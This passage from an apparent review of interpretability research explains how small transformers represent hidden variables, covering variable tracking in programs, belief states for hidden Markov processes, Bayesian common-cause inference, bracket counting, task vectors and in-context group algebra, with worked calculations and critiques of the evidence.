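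When the answer is not on an early line, the number usually moves along the chain. In the example, attention first moves it from the line "b = 8" to the token "b" in "q = b", then to the token "q" in "z = q". By layer 10, it has reached the "z" in the query. Heads in layer 11 move it to the colon at the end of the query, where the network gives its answer. Most of the movement between lines happens in layers 6 to 9. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and the third step, which suggests the network uses similar representations at different points in the chain.

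In four-step programs, however, the trace disappeared partway along the chain. The network might pass along variable names at first and fetch the number later. For example, if the "q" in "z = q" first picks up the information that q stands for b, the network can go from there directly to "b = 8". The edits changed only the number, so they couldn't detect variable names being passed along. Zhao and Du's theory predicts that attention learns to link a token to the next one in its chain before it learns to fetch the value directly.

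Wu and colleagues also tested whether the network stores numbers and names separately. They took the activation of the token after the equals sign and used classifiers to choose 10 of its dimensions that predicted the number on the line and 26 that predicted the name of the variable being assigned. Swapping only the number dimensions produced the expected answer 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name dimensions did so 87.08% of the time.

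The result for names is more informative than the one for values. In "b = 8", the token after the equals sign is the number itself, so finding the number there is expected. The name "b" comes before the equals sign, so attention has to copy it to the number's token. That token then holds both the value and a label that other lines can use to find it. The paper doesn't report a matched control with randomly chosen dimensions, but random changes would be unlikely to produce one particular digit so often.

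The network does not seem to keep a complete list of variables and their values in one place. Linear probes at the end of each line recovered at most 30.87% of the values assigned so far, and the complete list only 8.90% of the time. The probes might have missed a list that was encoded nonlinearly or spread over several tokens. But a network that only has to answer one query doesn't need a complete list, and the labelled tokens on each line would be enough to follow the chain. This evidence is almost the reverse of that for the robot programs, where probes could read much of the state but nobody had tested whether the network used it.

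### The shortcut that remained

The network kept its early preference for line 1 after it learned to follow chains. For most programs with the answer on line 1, the first layer still moved the number directly to the final colon, bypassing the chain. Swapping the colon's activation at layer 2 changed the answer in more than 80% of these cases throughout training. The corresponding shortcut for line 2 faded. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built its general method on top of the line-1 rule and overrides the rule only when necessary.

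The network gets nearly all ordinary test programs right, so the shortcut becomes visible when the programs change length. Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines, and accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, which had been the easiest case for the network early in training, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines.

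Longer chains gave a similar result. The network trained on chains of at most four steps but remained accurate on chains of up to 13 when the answer was not near the top of the program. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell as chains grew longer. The success on long chains is hard to interpret. The network has 12 layers, so it couldn't follow 13 steps at a rate of one per layer. If these programs still had 16 assignments, a 13-step chain would also leave only three other lines. One of them would be line 1, whose number is known to be wrong in these cases. Few other numbers would remain to choose from, so the test would be easier than the chain's length suggests.

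In other experiments, the network must compute with the values it finds. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a two-layer transformer that adds two numbers in modular arithmetic, where the total wraps around as on a clock. Either number may be given as a variable assigned earlier in the sequence. The paper also analyzes theoretically how training can combine the mechanism for finding a variable's value with the one for addition.

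## Unobserved causes and hidden states

In the robot programs, the starting grid and the commands determine every hidden state. When chance affects the hidden variable, the tokens only make some of its values more likely than others. The mixed Othello models had to estimate which of two games a list of moves came from, which is a simple version of this problem. If the hidden variable also keeps changing, a good predictor has to keep a probability for each possible value and update it after every token.

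### Hidden Markov processes and belief states

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states. The chance of each move depends only on the current state. At every step it also emits a token, and some states emit certain tokens more often than other states do. The training data contain the tokens but not the states.

A belief state is the set of probabilities assigned to the hidden states by an ideal observer who knows the rules of the process but sees only the tokens. It contains everything in the past tokens that helps predict future ones, and different sequences can lead to the same belief state.

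Several experiments use a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the token that matches its resulting state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.6, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.2.

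Suppose the observer starts with equal probabilities and sees an A. The belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the next token is B, the update has three steps:

1. Allow for the move. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48. States 2 and 3 get 0.26 each.
2. Multiply each probability by the chance that the state emits B. This gives 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096, 0.26 × 0.6 = 0.156 and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052.
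3. Divide by the total, 0.304, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new belief is about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

In general, if η is the old belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token x, then

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where multiplying by **1** adds up the entries. The order of the tokens matters. B followed by A would give (0.51, 0.32, 0.17), because recent tokens reveal more about the current state.

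### The geometry of beliefs

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, the beliefs produced by all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3 tokens and fitted a linear map from its 64-unit final activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

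The map also worked on the 80% of the data not used to fit it. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and refitted the map, it sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not just a result of fitting a flexible map to a complicated shape. The match improved gradually during training.

However, beliefs in Mess3 are closely related to next-token probabilities, which the last layer has to contain anyway. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many of this process's 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the network matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than distances between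 next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). A network trained only to predict the next token can still benefit from these distinctions, because they affect its predictions at later positions.

For this second process, the researchers found the full belief geometry only in the combined activations of all layers, not in any single layer. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the task without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require a linear representation.

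All this evidence comes from decoding, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs. It is also unclear how much of a decoded belief comes from training. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens. Linear probes recovered the beliefs well, but they did about equally well on an untrained network of the same design. Probes given only the last four tokens matched or outperformed both. The most recent tokens largely determine the belief in such processes, so a probe can compute the belief from any activation that preserves those tokens. This objection is weaker for Shai and colleagues' network, where the geometry improved with training.

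*Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions*, a 2025 workshop paper, varies the amount of large-scale structure in a hidden Markov process, meaning regularities that a coarser description would capture. Representations in the residual stream changed systematically with this structure. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and the abstract describes tracking representations rather than editing them.

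### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, attention first adds up a separate correction for each token, and the MLP then turns the sum into something close to the exact belief.

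The sum that attention computes is approximately

constrained belief = π + Σ [ P(current state | token at position s) − π ]

where π is the belief before any tokens and the sum runs over all positions s so far. For Mess3, a token's correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x with each step into the past, where x is the probability of moving to each other state. In the version above, x is 0.15 and the factor is 0.55.

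After the sequence A, B, the B contributes (−0.13, 0.27, −0.13). The earlier A contributes 0.55 × (0.27, −0.13, −0.13), or about (0.15, −0.07, −0.07). Adding both to (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) gives roughly (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while the exact belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The approximation leaves out how each token's meaning depends on the others.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this sum in the network's weights and activations. Attention weights decayed at about the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors that attention added to the residual stream pointed in three directions, one for each token, towards the corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed a different fractal from the true beliefs. The formula predicted its shape well for a middle range of emission probabilities, but less accurately outside that range.

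The theory also predicts when one attention head is not enough. If x is greater than 1/3, the process usually leaves its current state, and the factor 1 − 3x is negative. A token's correction should then alternate in sign with each step into the past. One head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head represented the geometry incompletely and made worse predictions. Adding a second head with opposite corrections solved the problem.

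This is better evidence for a mechanism than a probe's accuracy, because the theory predicted details of the weights and a failure of the architecture. Changing the number of heads is an intervention on the network's design, but it doesn't test how changing a trained network's belief affects its output.

### Replacing one belief with another

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, ran that test with two simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. Each agent has its own hidden state, and the transformer learns to predict their joint behaviour. An observer could assign a probability to every combination of hidden states, but under the paper's assumptions a separate belief about each agent is enough. If one agent has three possible states and the other has six, the combined belief needs 17 dimensions (18 probabilities that add up to 1), while separate beliefs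 need only 2 + 5 = 7.

The researchers found the two beliefs in separate parts of the residual stream. Linear probes recovered each with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. For this new pair of beliefs, Bayes' rule gives an exact prediction of the next token.

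Averaged over five training runs, the edit closed about 98% of the gap between the result of an ineffective edit and that exact prediction. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions gave intermediate predictions. This is strong evidence that the network uses the belief to make its predictions, at least for this process. The method failed for some of the other processes Ehrlich and colleagues tried.

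X's interventions suggest that such edits become harder to interpret when tokens reveal less about the hidden state. The experiment grouped activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and replaced one activation with the average of a cluster. The network's prediction should then match the distribution of tokens that the cluster's state emits. When tokens were informative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this target fell from 0.785 to 0.323 after the edit, but rose to 0.938 when the wrong cluster's average was used. With less informative tokens, the edit reduced it from 0.385 to 0.188. When tokens revealed very little, the edit's effect was no longer specific to the chosen state. Some of the remaining error is expected because the target assumes certainty about the state, and an observer of real sequences is rarely certain.

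Similar evidence comes from a language model that was not trained on these processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), replacing the belief in Qwen3.5-9B's activations generally moved its predictions towards the new belief. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect.

### Inferring a common cause

In the Markov experiments, researchers tested the networks on the same kinds of inference used in training. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) withheld one kind of inference from training and tested whether networks could generalize to it from other data.

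Their data consist of groups of three tokens separated by a delimiter. Each group comes from one of three contexts, and each context has its own six tokens. A context describes a common cause, called the parent, and its two effects, called the children. Each of these is either positive or negative. The parent is equally likely to be either, and each child independently takes the same value as the parent with probability p. The three contexts have p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

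For example, one context might use these tokens:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | K | L |
| First child | M | N |
| Second child | R | S |

If all three variables are positive, the group contains K, M and R in random order. When the parent comes first, the network can use it directly to predict the children, but when it comes last, the network has to infer it from the children.

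The calculation is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a positive parent divided by the probability of a negative one. A positive child adds λ = log(p / (1 − p)), and a negative child subtracts it. With p = 0.8, λ is log 4, or about 1.39:

| Children seen | Log-odds of a positive parent | Probability of a positive parent |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| M, R | 2.77 | 0.94 |
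| M, S | 0 | 0.50 |
| N, S | −2.77 | 0.06 |

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, two layers and one attention head per layer. They withheld inferences from each context in turn, using 15 random seeds per context. In the held-out context, whenever the parent came after both children, they excluded the parent from the prediction task and prevented later positions from attending to it. The networks therefore had no examples from which to learn that M and R make K likely, or how likely.

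### Why the held-out context is a strong test

A network that memorises answers for pairs of children would fail this test, because it never receives the answers for the held-out pairs. It also can't reuse answers from the other contexts, since they share no tokens with the held-out one. To pass, a network has to treat M and R like the corresponding tokens in the other contexts and combine their evidence in the same way. It can't identify the parent by position, because the tokens appear in random order.

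However, the network has seen the held-out tokens in other groups in the same context, from which it learns that M alone makes K likely and that R alone does too. It could therefore favour K after M and R by adding these two associations. In this task, Bayes' rule also requires adding the evidence for the parent, so a network that chooses the more likely parent could be doing either a Bayesian calculation or a rough sum. The strength of the prediction is more informative, because under Bayes' rule two agreeing children should give exactly twice the log-odds of one.

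The networks partly passed this test. On held-out inferences, their error (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact probabilities) was about ten times their average error but far below a random baseline's. They were particularly good at predicting that the missing token would be a parent. After one child, the log-odds in the held-out context were close to λ, but after two agreeing children they fell short of 2λ.

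The networks' predictions were also consistent with other relationships between the variables. Swapping the order of two observed tokens had little effect on the next prediction. Once the parent was known, changing one child's value barely affected the prediction for the other, which is correct because the children are related only through the parent. Changing the parent's value shifted the prediction by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible change.

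For each network, Mohammadpour and Franke selected the training checkpoint whose predictions on validation data were closest to the exact Bayesian probabilities. The results therefore show what these networks can learn, but may overstate how Bayesian they are at an arbitrary point in training.

### The belief coordinate and LayerNorm

The input vectors already reflected the tokens' roles. In each context, they differed most by variable (the parent or one of the two children) and less by whether the value was positive or negative. The gap between a variable's two values was wider in contexts with a larger p, where the values provide stronger evidence.

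The researchers copied each layer's attention output from one run into another and found that only one of the two attention layers mattered for the task in each network. The first layer carried the relevant information in 31 networks, and the second did in the other 14. The layer that mattered weighted tokens by position, whatever the tokens were, and its output combined with the existing activation was roughly the average of the two tokens' vectors.

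Averaging produces a belief coordinate, a direction in activation space that encodes whether the evidence favours a positive or a negative parent. Two positive children average to the same value as one, and a positive and a negative child cancel out. The coordinate therefore takes only three values (positive, zero and negative), although the correct log-odds take five (2λ, λ, 0, −λ and −2λ).

The missing factor comes mostly from LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales an activation before the network produces its output:

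LayerNorm(h) = γ × (h − μ) / σ + b

where μ is the average of the activation's units, σ measures how widely they vary around that average, and γ and b are learned. When σ is smaller, everything that remains in the activation becomes larger after the division.

The vectors that identify the three variables, measured from their average, add up to zero, so averaging two of them gives minus half of the third. This partial cancellation makes the whole activation smaller after two children than after one, while the belief coordinate stays about the same. LayerNorm divides by the activation's standard deviation, σ, so the coordinate has a stronger effect after two children. For example, if the coordinate is 1 in both cases and σ falls from 4 to 2.5, the coordinate's contribution after LayerNorm rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

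This also explains the shortfall in the held-out context, where σ² fell only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so LayerNorm amplified the belief less. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the difference to many small misalignments between parts of the network rather than to a single faulty component.

The researchers describe the mechanism as shared across contexts. They found the same arrangement of roles and the same way of combining evidence in each context. But they analyse the arrangement within one context at a time, so it could still occupy different directions in different contexts, as happened for Classic and Iago in *MetaOthello*.

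### Changing the belief about the cause

If the network uses the belief coordinate as a belief about the parent, then changing it should affect two predictions after one child. It should change the probability of each parent value, and also that of each value of the other child, called the sibling. Bayes' rule links the two:

2 P(sibling positive) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2 P(parent positive) − 1)

With p = 0.8, raising the probability that the parent is positive from 0.5 to 0.9 should raise the probability that a sibling is positive from 0.5 to 0.74. The sibling's probability should change less because the parent only partly determines the sibling's value.

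Mohammadpour and Franke added different amounts of the belief direction to the activation just after the relevant attention layer. After one child, an edit equal to one child's evidence shifted the parent's log-odds by slightly less than λ. After two children, the same edit had a larger effect, by about the factor expected from LayerNorm. Across all edit sizes, the sibling's probability closely followed Bayes' rule, with the smallest error where the dependency was strongest. They tested all 45 networks in all three contexts, including the held-out one.

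This is a more demanding test than changing one answer, because a vector that only made K more likely would leave the sibling unchanged, and one that favoured all positive tokens equally would usually change the sibling by the wrong amount. The result is evidence for a functional abstraction that links the parent to both its effects.

However, the edit happens close to the output, so the network might have learned a direction that raises the scores of positive parent and sibling tokens in the right proportions, without first forming a belief and computing both scores from it. In such a small network, those two descriptions may amount to nearly the same mechanism. The comparison with Bayes' rule also doesn't replace a matched control.

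The data also limit what the networks can learn about the parent. The tokens could have exactly the same probabilities if one child caused the parent and the parent caused the other child. The networks can therefore learn that the parent accounts for the relationship between the children, but not that it causes both. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that no method could recover the parent's precise causal role from these data.

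### Text about causal models

Data that describe interventions can distinguish such causal structures. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a 12-layer transformer on artificial-language text describing 59,049 small causal models. Each model has four variables, and each variable is the sum of a constant, random noise and the weighted values of earlier variables. Each of the ten constants and weights is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. An arbitrary four-letter code identifies each causal model in the text.

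One kind of text lists values that a model produced, often after someone fixed one or two of its variables. Another kind contains answers to counterfactual questions about what would have happened if a variable had been different. For example, suppose the second variable equals the first plus 1 plus noise, and the first is observed to be 2 and the second 3.1. The noise must be 0.1, so if the first variable had been −1, the second would have been 0.1.

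For 1,000 of the causal models, the training text contained values but no counterfactual answers. The network still answered counterfactual questions about these models with an average error of 0.016, about the same as for the others (0.017) and far below the error from always giving the average answer (2.237). It therefore hadn't memorised the answers. As in the common-cause experiment, it learned a kind of inference from some cases and applied it to others for which it had only the underlying data.

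Butkus and Kriegeskorte then trained linear probes to recover each weight from the activation at the end of the four-letter code. In the first two layers, accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. In later layers, the probes decoded one constant almost perfectly, but accuracy for most weights never exceeded 80%. Because the codes are arbitrary, the network must have learned which causal model each code stands for.

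To test whether the network uses the weights decoded by the probe, the researchers used gradient descent to change an activation until the probe's output for the weight between the first two variables went from 0 to 1. The network's answers to a counterfactual question then matched the correct answers for the altered causal model. The result is specific because the edit had to produce suitable answers for all four variables.

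But the paper shows this edit for only one question, so it doesn't establish how often such edits work. The researchers also made the edit in layer 3, where their probe for that weight was only 40% accurate on causal models it had not been trained on. It is surprising that the edit succeeded with such an inaccurate probe. Layer 3 may already contain the relevant information in a form the probe decodes poorly, or the example may be unrepresentative.

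### Counting brackets

A hidden variable can also be a running count. Counter languages are sets of strings that a machine can check by counting. One example mixes several kinds of bracket and requires each kind to balance on its own, so "( [ ) ]" is valid even though the pairs cross. The number of open brackets of each kind is the depth of an imaginary stack. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained transformers on four such languages and found that probes could recover these depths from the activations.

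Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested whether removing this information harms the predictions. A one-layer transformer learned to list all the tokens that could legally come next, and a linear probe learned to read the depth for each kind of bracket. Singh took the main direction w from the probe's weights and removed it from the final activation h:

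h′ = h − α (w · h) w

α sets how much of the direction to remove, from none at 0 to all at 1. As α increased, the share of strings the network got completely right fell almost to zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

The collapse is partly due to the strict measure, which counts a whole string as wrong if it contains a single error. A network that is right at 95% of positions, with independent errors, would get only about 8% of 50-token strings completely right. Accuracy at individual positions also fell, but by less.

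The random directions are a useful matched control, and the result shows that the output depends on the direction Singh removed, but not that this direction represents depth. An opening bracket is always legal, and a closing bracket is legal whenever at least one bracket of its kind is open, so the output layer only needs information about whether each depth is zero. A direction that represented whether a closing bracket is legal would be correlated with depth, and removing it would ruin the predictions just as much.

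To establish what the value means, Singh would have to change it and check the result. Changing a depth from 1 to 0 should make one kind of closing bracket illegal without affecting the other kinds. Changing it from 3 to 2 should make no immediate difference but allow one fewer closing bracket later. Editing the final activation can't test this later effect, because no later position uses that activation. In a one-layer transformer, attention uses only the input vectors of earlier tokens, so the network must recompute each count at every position rather than update a stored one. Singh suggests editing inside the network as a next step.

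Sharma and colleagues found that removing depth directions did almost no harm in their nested-bracket networks, where depth doesn't identify the right closing bracket. They tested the role of the most recent open bracket with restoration as well as removal. They ran the network on a corrupted input and replaced its activations at the closing bracket's position with those from the original input. Doing this before the second layer's attention step recovered none of the correct answers, while doing it afterwards recovered all of them. The activation after that step therefore contained enough information to produce the right answer, which removal alone could not have shown.

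## Tasks and symbol roles inferred within one sequence

The mixed Othello models had to work out which of two games a list of moves came from. Researchers can also train a transformer on sequences that each follow their own rule, with far too many possible rules to learn one by one. For example:

5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,

The next number should be 6, because the second number in each pair is 4 more than the first. Nothing in the sequence names this function, so the network has to infer it from the examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

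The abstract task variable here is k, the number to add. A network could infer that k = 4 and add it to 2. It could instead average 5 and 7, the outputs for the closest earlier inputs, 1 and 3. This also gives 6, although the network never represents k. Attention is well suited to such weighted averaging, but averaging fails on an input such as 50, which is far from every example.

### Task vectors in small transformers

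A task vector is an activation that carries the inferred task. The usual test for one has four steps:

1. Run the network on examples of a function f and record the activation at one position and layer.
2. Give the network a new input with no examples.
3. Insert the recorded activation at the same layer.
4. Check whether the network gives the value of f for the new input.

The recorded activation can't contain the answer, because the new input was absent from the first run.

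Earlier work had found task vectors in pretrained language models. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for them in small transformers trained from scratch. In their main task, every sequence had six hidden weights, and the output was the sum of six input numbers, each multiplied by its weight. Given only a task vector, a three-layer network had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. It did somewhat better when given the examples themselves.

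Whether a task vector formed depended on the format of the data. One formed when each output came directly after its input and the sequence began with a placeholder token. There was no sign of one when a separator stood between input and output, which was the format used in the earlier work on language models.

In three-layer networks, the task vector was usually in the second layer. In deeper networks trained on the same task, no single layer stood out, and in eight-layer networks, inserting the vectors produced nearly random predictions. Yang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks spread the task information over several layers, or compute the answer from the examples without first storing the task. Task vectors were clearest at about the point where further examples stopped improving the predictions, and became less distinct after that.

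The insertion test shows that the network can use the vector when it has no other information about the task, but not that it relies on the vector when it can also attend to the examples. A failed test rules out only a task representation that fits into one position at one layer. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the context. If so, the vector may be closer to a blended example than to a separate statement of the rule.

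Yang and colleagues then added a second training objective, which rewarded the network for answering correctly from an inserted vector alone. Eight-layer networks trained this way did about as well with the vector as with the examples, if the researchers inserted the vector in a middle or late layer. Transformers can therefore learn to compress a task into one vector, but ordinary training doesn't always teach them to.

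### Moving along a numerical parameter

When tasks differ only in a number, their task vectors might encode that number directly. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tests this with two-layer transformers trained on the adding task above. The task vectors for different values of k lay almost entirely on a line, and moving along it changed the number the network added by roughly the expected amount. For example, the midpoint between the vectors for "add 2" and "add 6" should make the network add about 4.

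This edit tests more than copying a task vector from one run to another does, because the midpoint comes from arithmetic on two other vectors, with no examples of adding 4. The edit's success suggests that the network treats position along the line as a quantity.

In another task, the network predicted points on a circle whose radius varied from sequence to sequence. The task vectors lay in a two-dimensional space, arranged smoothly by radius, and inserting them controlled the radius of the predicted path. This encoding is less direct than the line for k because it uses two dimensions to represent a single number.

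The paper reports a comparable edit in Gemma 2 27B, a pretrained language model. The researchers copied the output of two attention heads from prompts that asked for a country's calling code into prompts that asked for a capital. The model's top answer then became the capital of the country in the calling-code prompt more than 40% of the time.

### A correct task variable that doesn't improve prediction

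In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that infers the task variable generalises better than one that averages nearby examples. They did this by forcing networks to use an explicit task variable.

One study compared a standard transformer with a two-part model. The first part, also a transformer, compresses the examples into a short vector. The second part predicts the answer from only this vector and the query, so it can't compare the query with the examples directly. Both models answered one query at a time and could attend in both directions, so they were not next-token predictors.

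The tasks included regression, classification, visual puzzles from IQ tests, a game of stones and potions, and predicting gene activity from real experiments. All the models did well on new data like the training data, with the standard transformer slightly ahead. In harder tests, the researchers drew the regression and classification queries from a distribution three times as wide, and for the other tasks they combined familiar parts of the task variable in new ways. All the models failed the harder regression test and did fairly well on the rest, and the explicit task variable didn't help significantly.

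Linear probes could recover the true variable from the short vector in most tasks, and training the vector to encode the variable more accurately brought almost no improvement. These results suggest that a missing variable was not the explanation.

The problem was in the second part of the model. When Mittal and colleagues replaced it with the true formula, the model solved most of the harder tests. Suppose the output is z × x, the examples show that z is 2, and nearly all training queries lie between −2 and 2. The second part only has to approximate 2x within that range, so for a query of 6 it may give a wrong answer even with the correct z. The true formula gives 12. The main exception was a regression task in which the hidden variable was all the weights of a small neural network, which were probably too hard to infer accurately from the examples.

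The researchers also used distributed alignment search to find the coordinates that carried the task variable, then edited them. When they edited the short vector in the two-part model, its predictions matched the variable's new value, but the same method failed in the standard transformer. The design partly explains this difference, because everything the two-part model learns from the examples has to pass through the short vector. A standard transformer could spread the same information over many positions and layers, where the search might miss it.

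The two-part model therefore contained a decodable task variable that its predictions depended on in the right way, but it still failed outside its training range. Successful edits show what a network uses to predict, but not that it has learned the rule in a general form.

Yang and colleagues found some benefits from training networks to form task vectors. These networks adapted much better than ordinary ones when the function changed partway through a sequence. The gains were slight in the regression task with six weights, where the harder test squared the inputs. These findings are compatible with those of Mittal and colleagues, whose regression test moved the queries, while Yang and colleagues changed the function or the context. Yang and colleagues' networks could also still attend to the examples.

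A single value for the task may be a poor summary when the examples fit several tasks. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences from about 12,000 related hidden Markov processes. The networks' predictions were close to those of an ideal Bayesian observer at the very start of a sequence, moved away while many processes were still possible, and then moved closer again. Networks of every size tested showed this pattern.

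Another predictor in the study samples several possible tasks, predicts the next token for each, and averages the predictions. It outperformed the smallest network, which had 1.1 million parameters, and improved with more samples. But the largest network did better on its own, so separating task inference from prediction does not always help.

### Algebra with symbols that change meaning

In the tasks so far, the function changes but the tokens keep their meaning, so "5" is always the number five. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence, so the network has to infer what it can about them from how they combine. The variable assignments in Wu and colleagues' programs also changed from one program to the next, but they were written out in each program.

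The sequences describe groups. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the same set, subject to a few rules. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 form a group under addition if totals wrap around after 2, so that 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. If d stands for 0, k for 1 and p for 2, a sequence might contain these facts:

kk = p, kp = d, pd = p

In another sequence, k might stand for 0, p for 1 and d for 2. Then the same three questions have different answers:

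kk = k, kp = p, pd = k

A network that memorised the answer to "kk" would therefore often be wrong. A network doesn't need to work out exactly what every symbol means, and sometimes it can't. In this group, swapping 1 and 2 leaves every equation true, so no number of facts could determine which symbol stands for 1.

The main network had four layers and learned from sequences of 200 facts written with 16 symbols. A sequence could mix several groups, each with its own symbols. The training data included groups of 3 to 10 elements that work like addition on a clock, and groups that describe the rotations and reflections of a triangle, square or pentagon.

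In sequences this long, about 90% of questions can be answered by copying an earlier fact, so Todd and colleagues also tested questions for which neither the fact nor its reversed form appeared elsewhere. With enough facts, the network was almost always right on these too, and it acquired this ability abruptly during training.

### Separating the possible strategies

Several strategies may give the right answer to the same question. If d is the identity, the element that leaves every other element unchanged, a network could answer "dp" by applying that rule or by copying an earlier "dp = p". The researchers therefore built five kinds of test sequence, each with the facts that one strategy needs. Only the sequences that tested copying contained the exact fact asked for.

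| Strategy | Facts available for the question xy | Accuracy, 50 facts | Accuracy, 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The same fact, xy = z | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed copying | The reversed fact, yx = z | 98% | 99% |
| Identity | A fact showing that x or y is the identity | 99% | 98% |
| Cancellation | The other facts with x on the left or y on the right | 97% | 76% |
| Associativity | Facts that give the answer when chained together | 60.2% | 40% |

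Associativity means that (ab)c = a(bc). If the context contains gh = y, xg = f and fh = z, then xy = x(gh) = (xg)h = fh = z. The network only partly learned to use associativity this way. It doesn't apply cancellation perfectly either, since its accuracy on cancellation was high with 50 facts but fell in longer sequences.

Todd and colleagues also calculated how many ordinary questions the strategies could solve. When copying was impossible, identity, cancellation and associativity together covered 84.7% of questions, averaged over sequence lengths, and the network answered 87.3% correctly. Other methods probably account for more of the network's success than this 2.6-point gap, because the 84.7% includes every question that associativity could solve, and the network correctly answered only about 60% of the questions designed to test associativity.

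### Copying and identity

The researchers found the copying mechanism by moving the output of one attention head at a time from a sequence where copying was possible to one where it wasn't. One head in the last layer raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. That head was also the only one with a strong effect on reversed copying, raising the probability by 0.48.

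This head copies facts whether or not they are true or relevant. When the researchers inserted a false duplicate of a fact, the head promoted both the right and the wrong answer. It also copies reversed facts in groups where order matters. For example, rotating a square and then reflecting it usually gives a different result from reflecting it first. In such groups, the head's top choice was the attended symbol 97% of the time but the right answer only 32.5% of the time. Other parts of the network have to correct these errors.

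The identity mechanism combines two simpler operations. One head raises the scores of both symbols in the question. The copying head also attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity, and lowers the score of the identity symbol. For the question "dp", where d is the identity, the network raises the scores of d and p, then lowers the score of d, which leaves p.

In the last attention layer, a single direction separated questions that contained the identity from those that didn't. Todd and colleagues added this direction to the activations for 5,000 questions without an identity. The network then answered with one of the two symbols in the question 99.2% of the time, and gave both almost equal scores. The direction therefore seems to represent only that the answer is one of those two symbols, though a probe alone might have suggested that it represents whether the question contains the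 identity.

To select which symbol the network would give as its answer, the researchers also inserted a false fact suggesting that one of the symbols was the identity. When the false fact suggested the left-hand symbol, the network answered with the right-hand one 96.1% of the time. In the opposite case, it answered with the left-hand symbol 79.6% of the time. Steering in the other direction cancelled the effect of the false facts and restored the correct answer 97% of the time. The paper reports no matched control, but general damage to the network is unlikely to produce such specific answers.

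### Ruling out the wrong answers

The cancellation strategy uses the fact that combining x with two different elements always gives two different results. If xa = b and y is not a, then xy can't be b.

Suppose that the context contains these facts from a group with four elements, and the question is "kp":

kd = k, kk = p, pp = d, tk = d

The possible answers are the symbols known to belong to the group: d, k, p and t. The first two facts share k on the left, so they rule out k and p. The third shares p on the right and rules out d, which leaves t. The network therefore needs two sets, the symbols in the group and the symbols already ruled out, and the answer is the symbol in the first set but not the second.

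Todd and colleagues tested for each set with an interchange intervention. They trained a projection W to select a 16-dimensional part of the last attention layer's output. If a is this output on the source sequence and a′ is the output on the base sequence, the edit is

a′ ← W a + (I − W) a′

where I leaves a vector unchanged, so I − W keeps everything outside the selected part. Suppose the source sequence has the group d, k, p and t, while the base has d, k, p and m and rules out d, k and p. The normal answer to the base is m. If W carries the set of group members, the edited network should answer t. It gave the expected answer more than 99% of the time.

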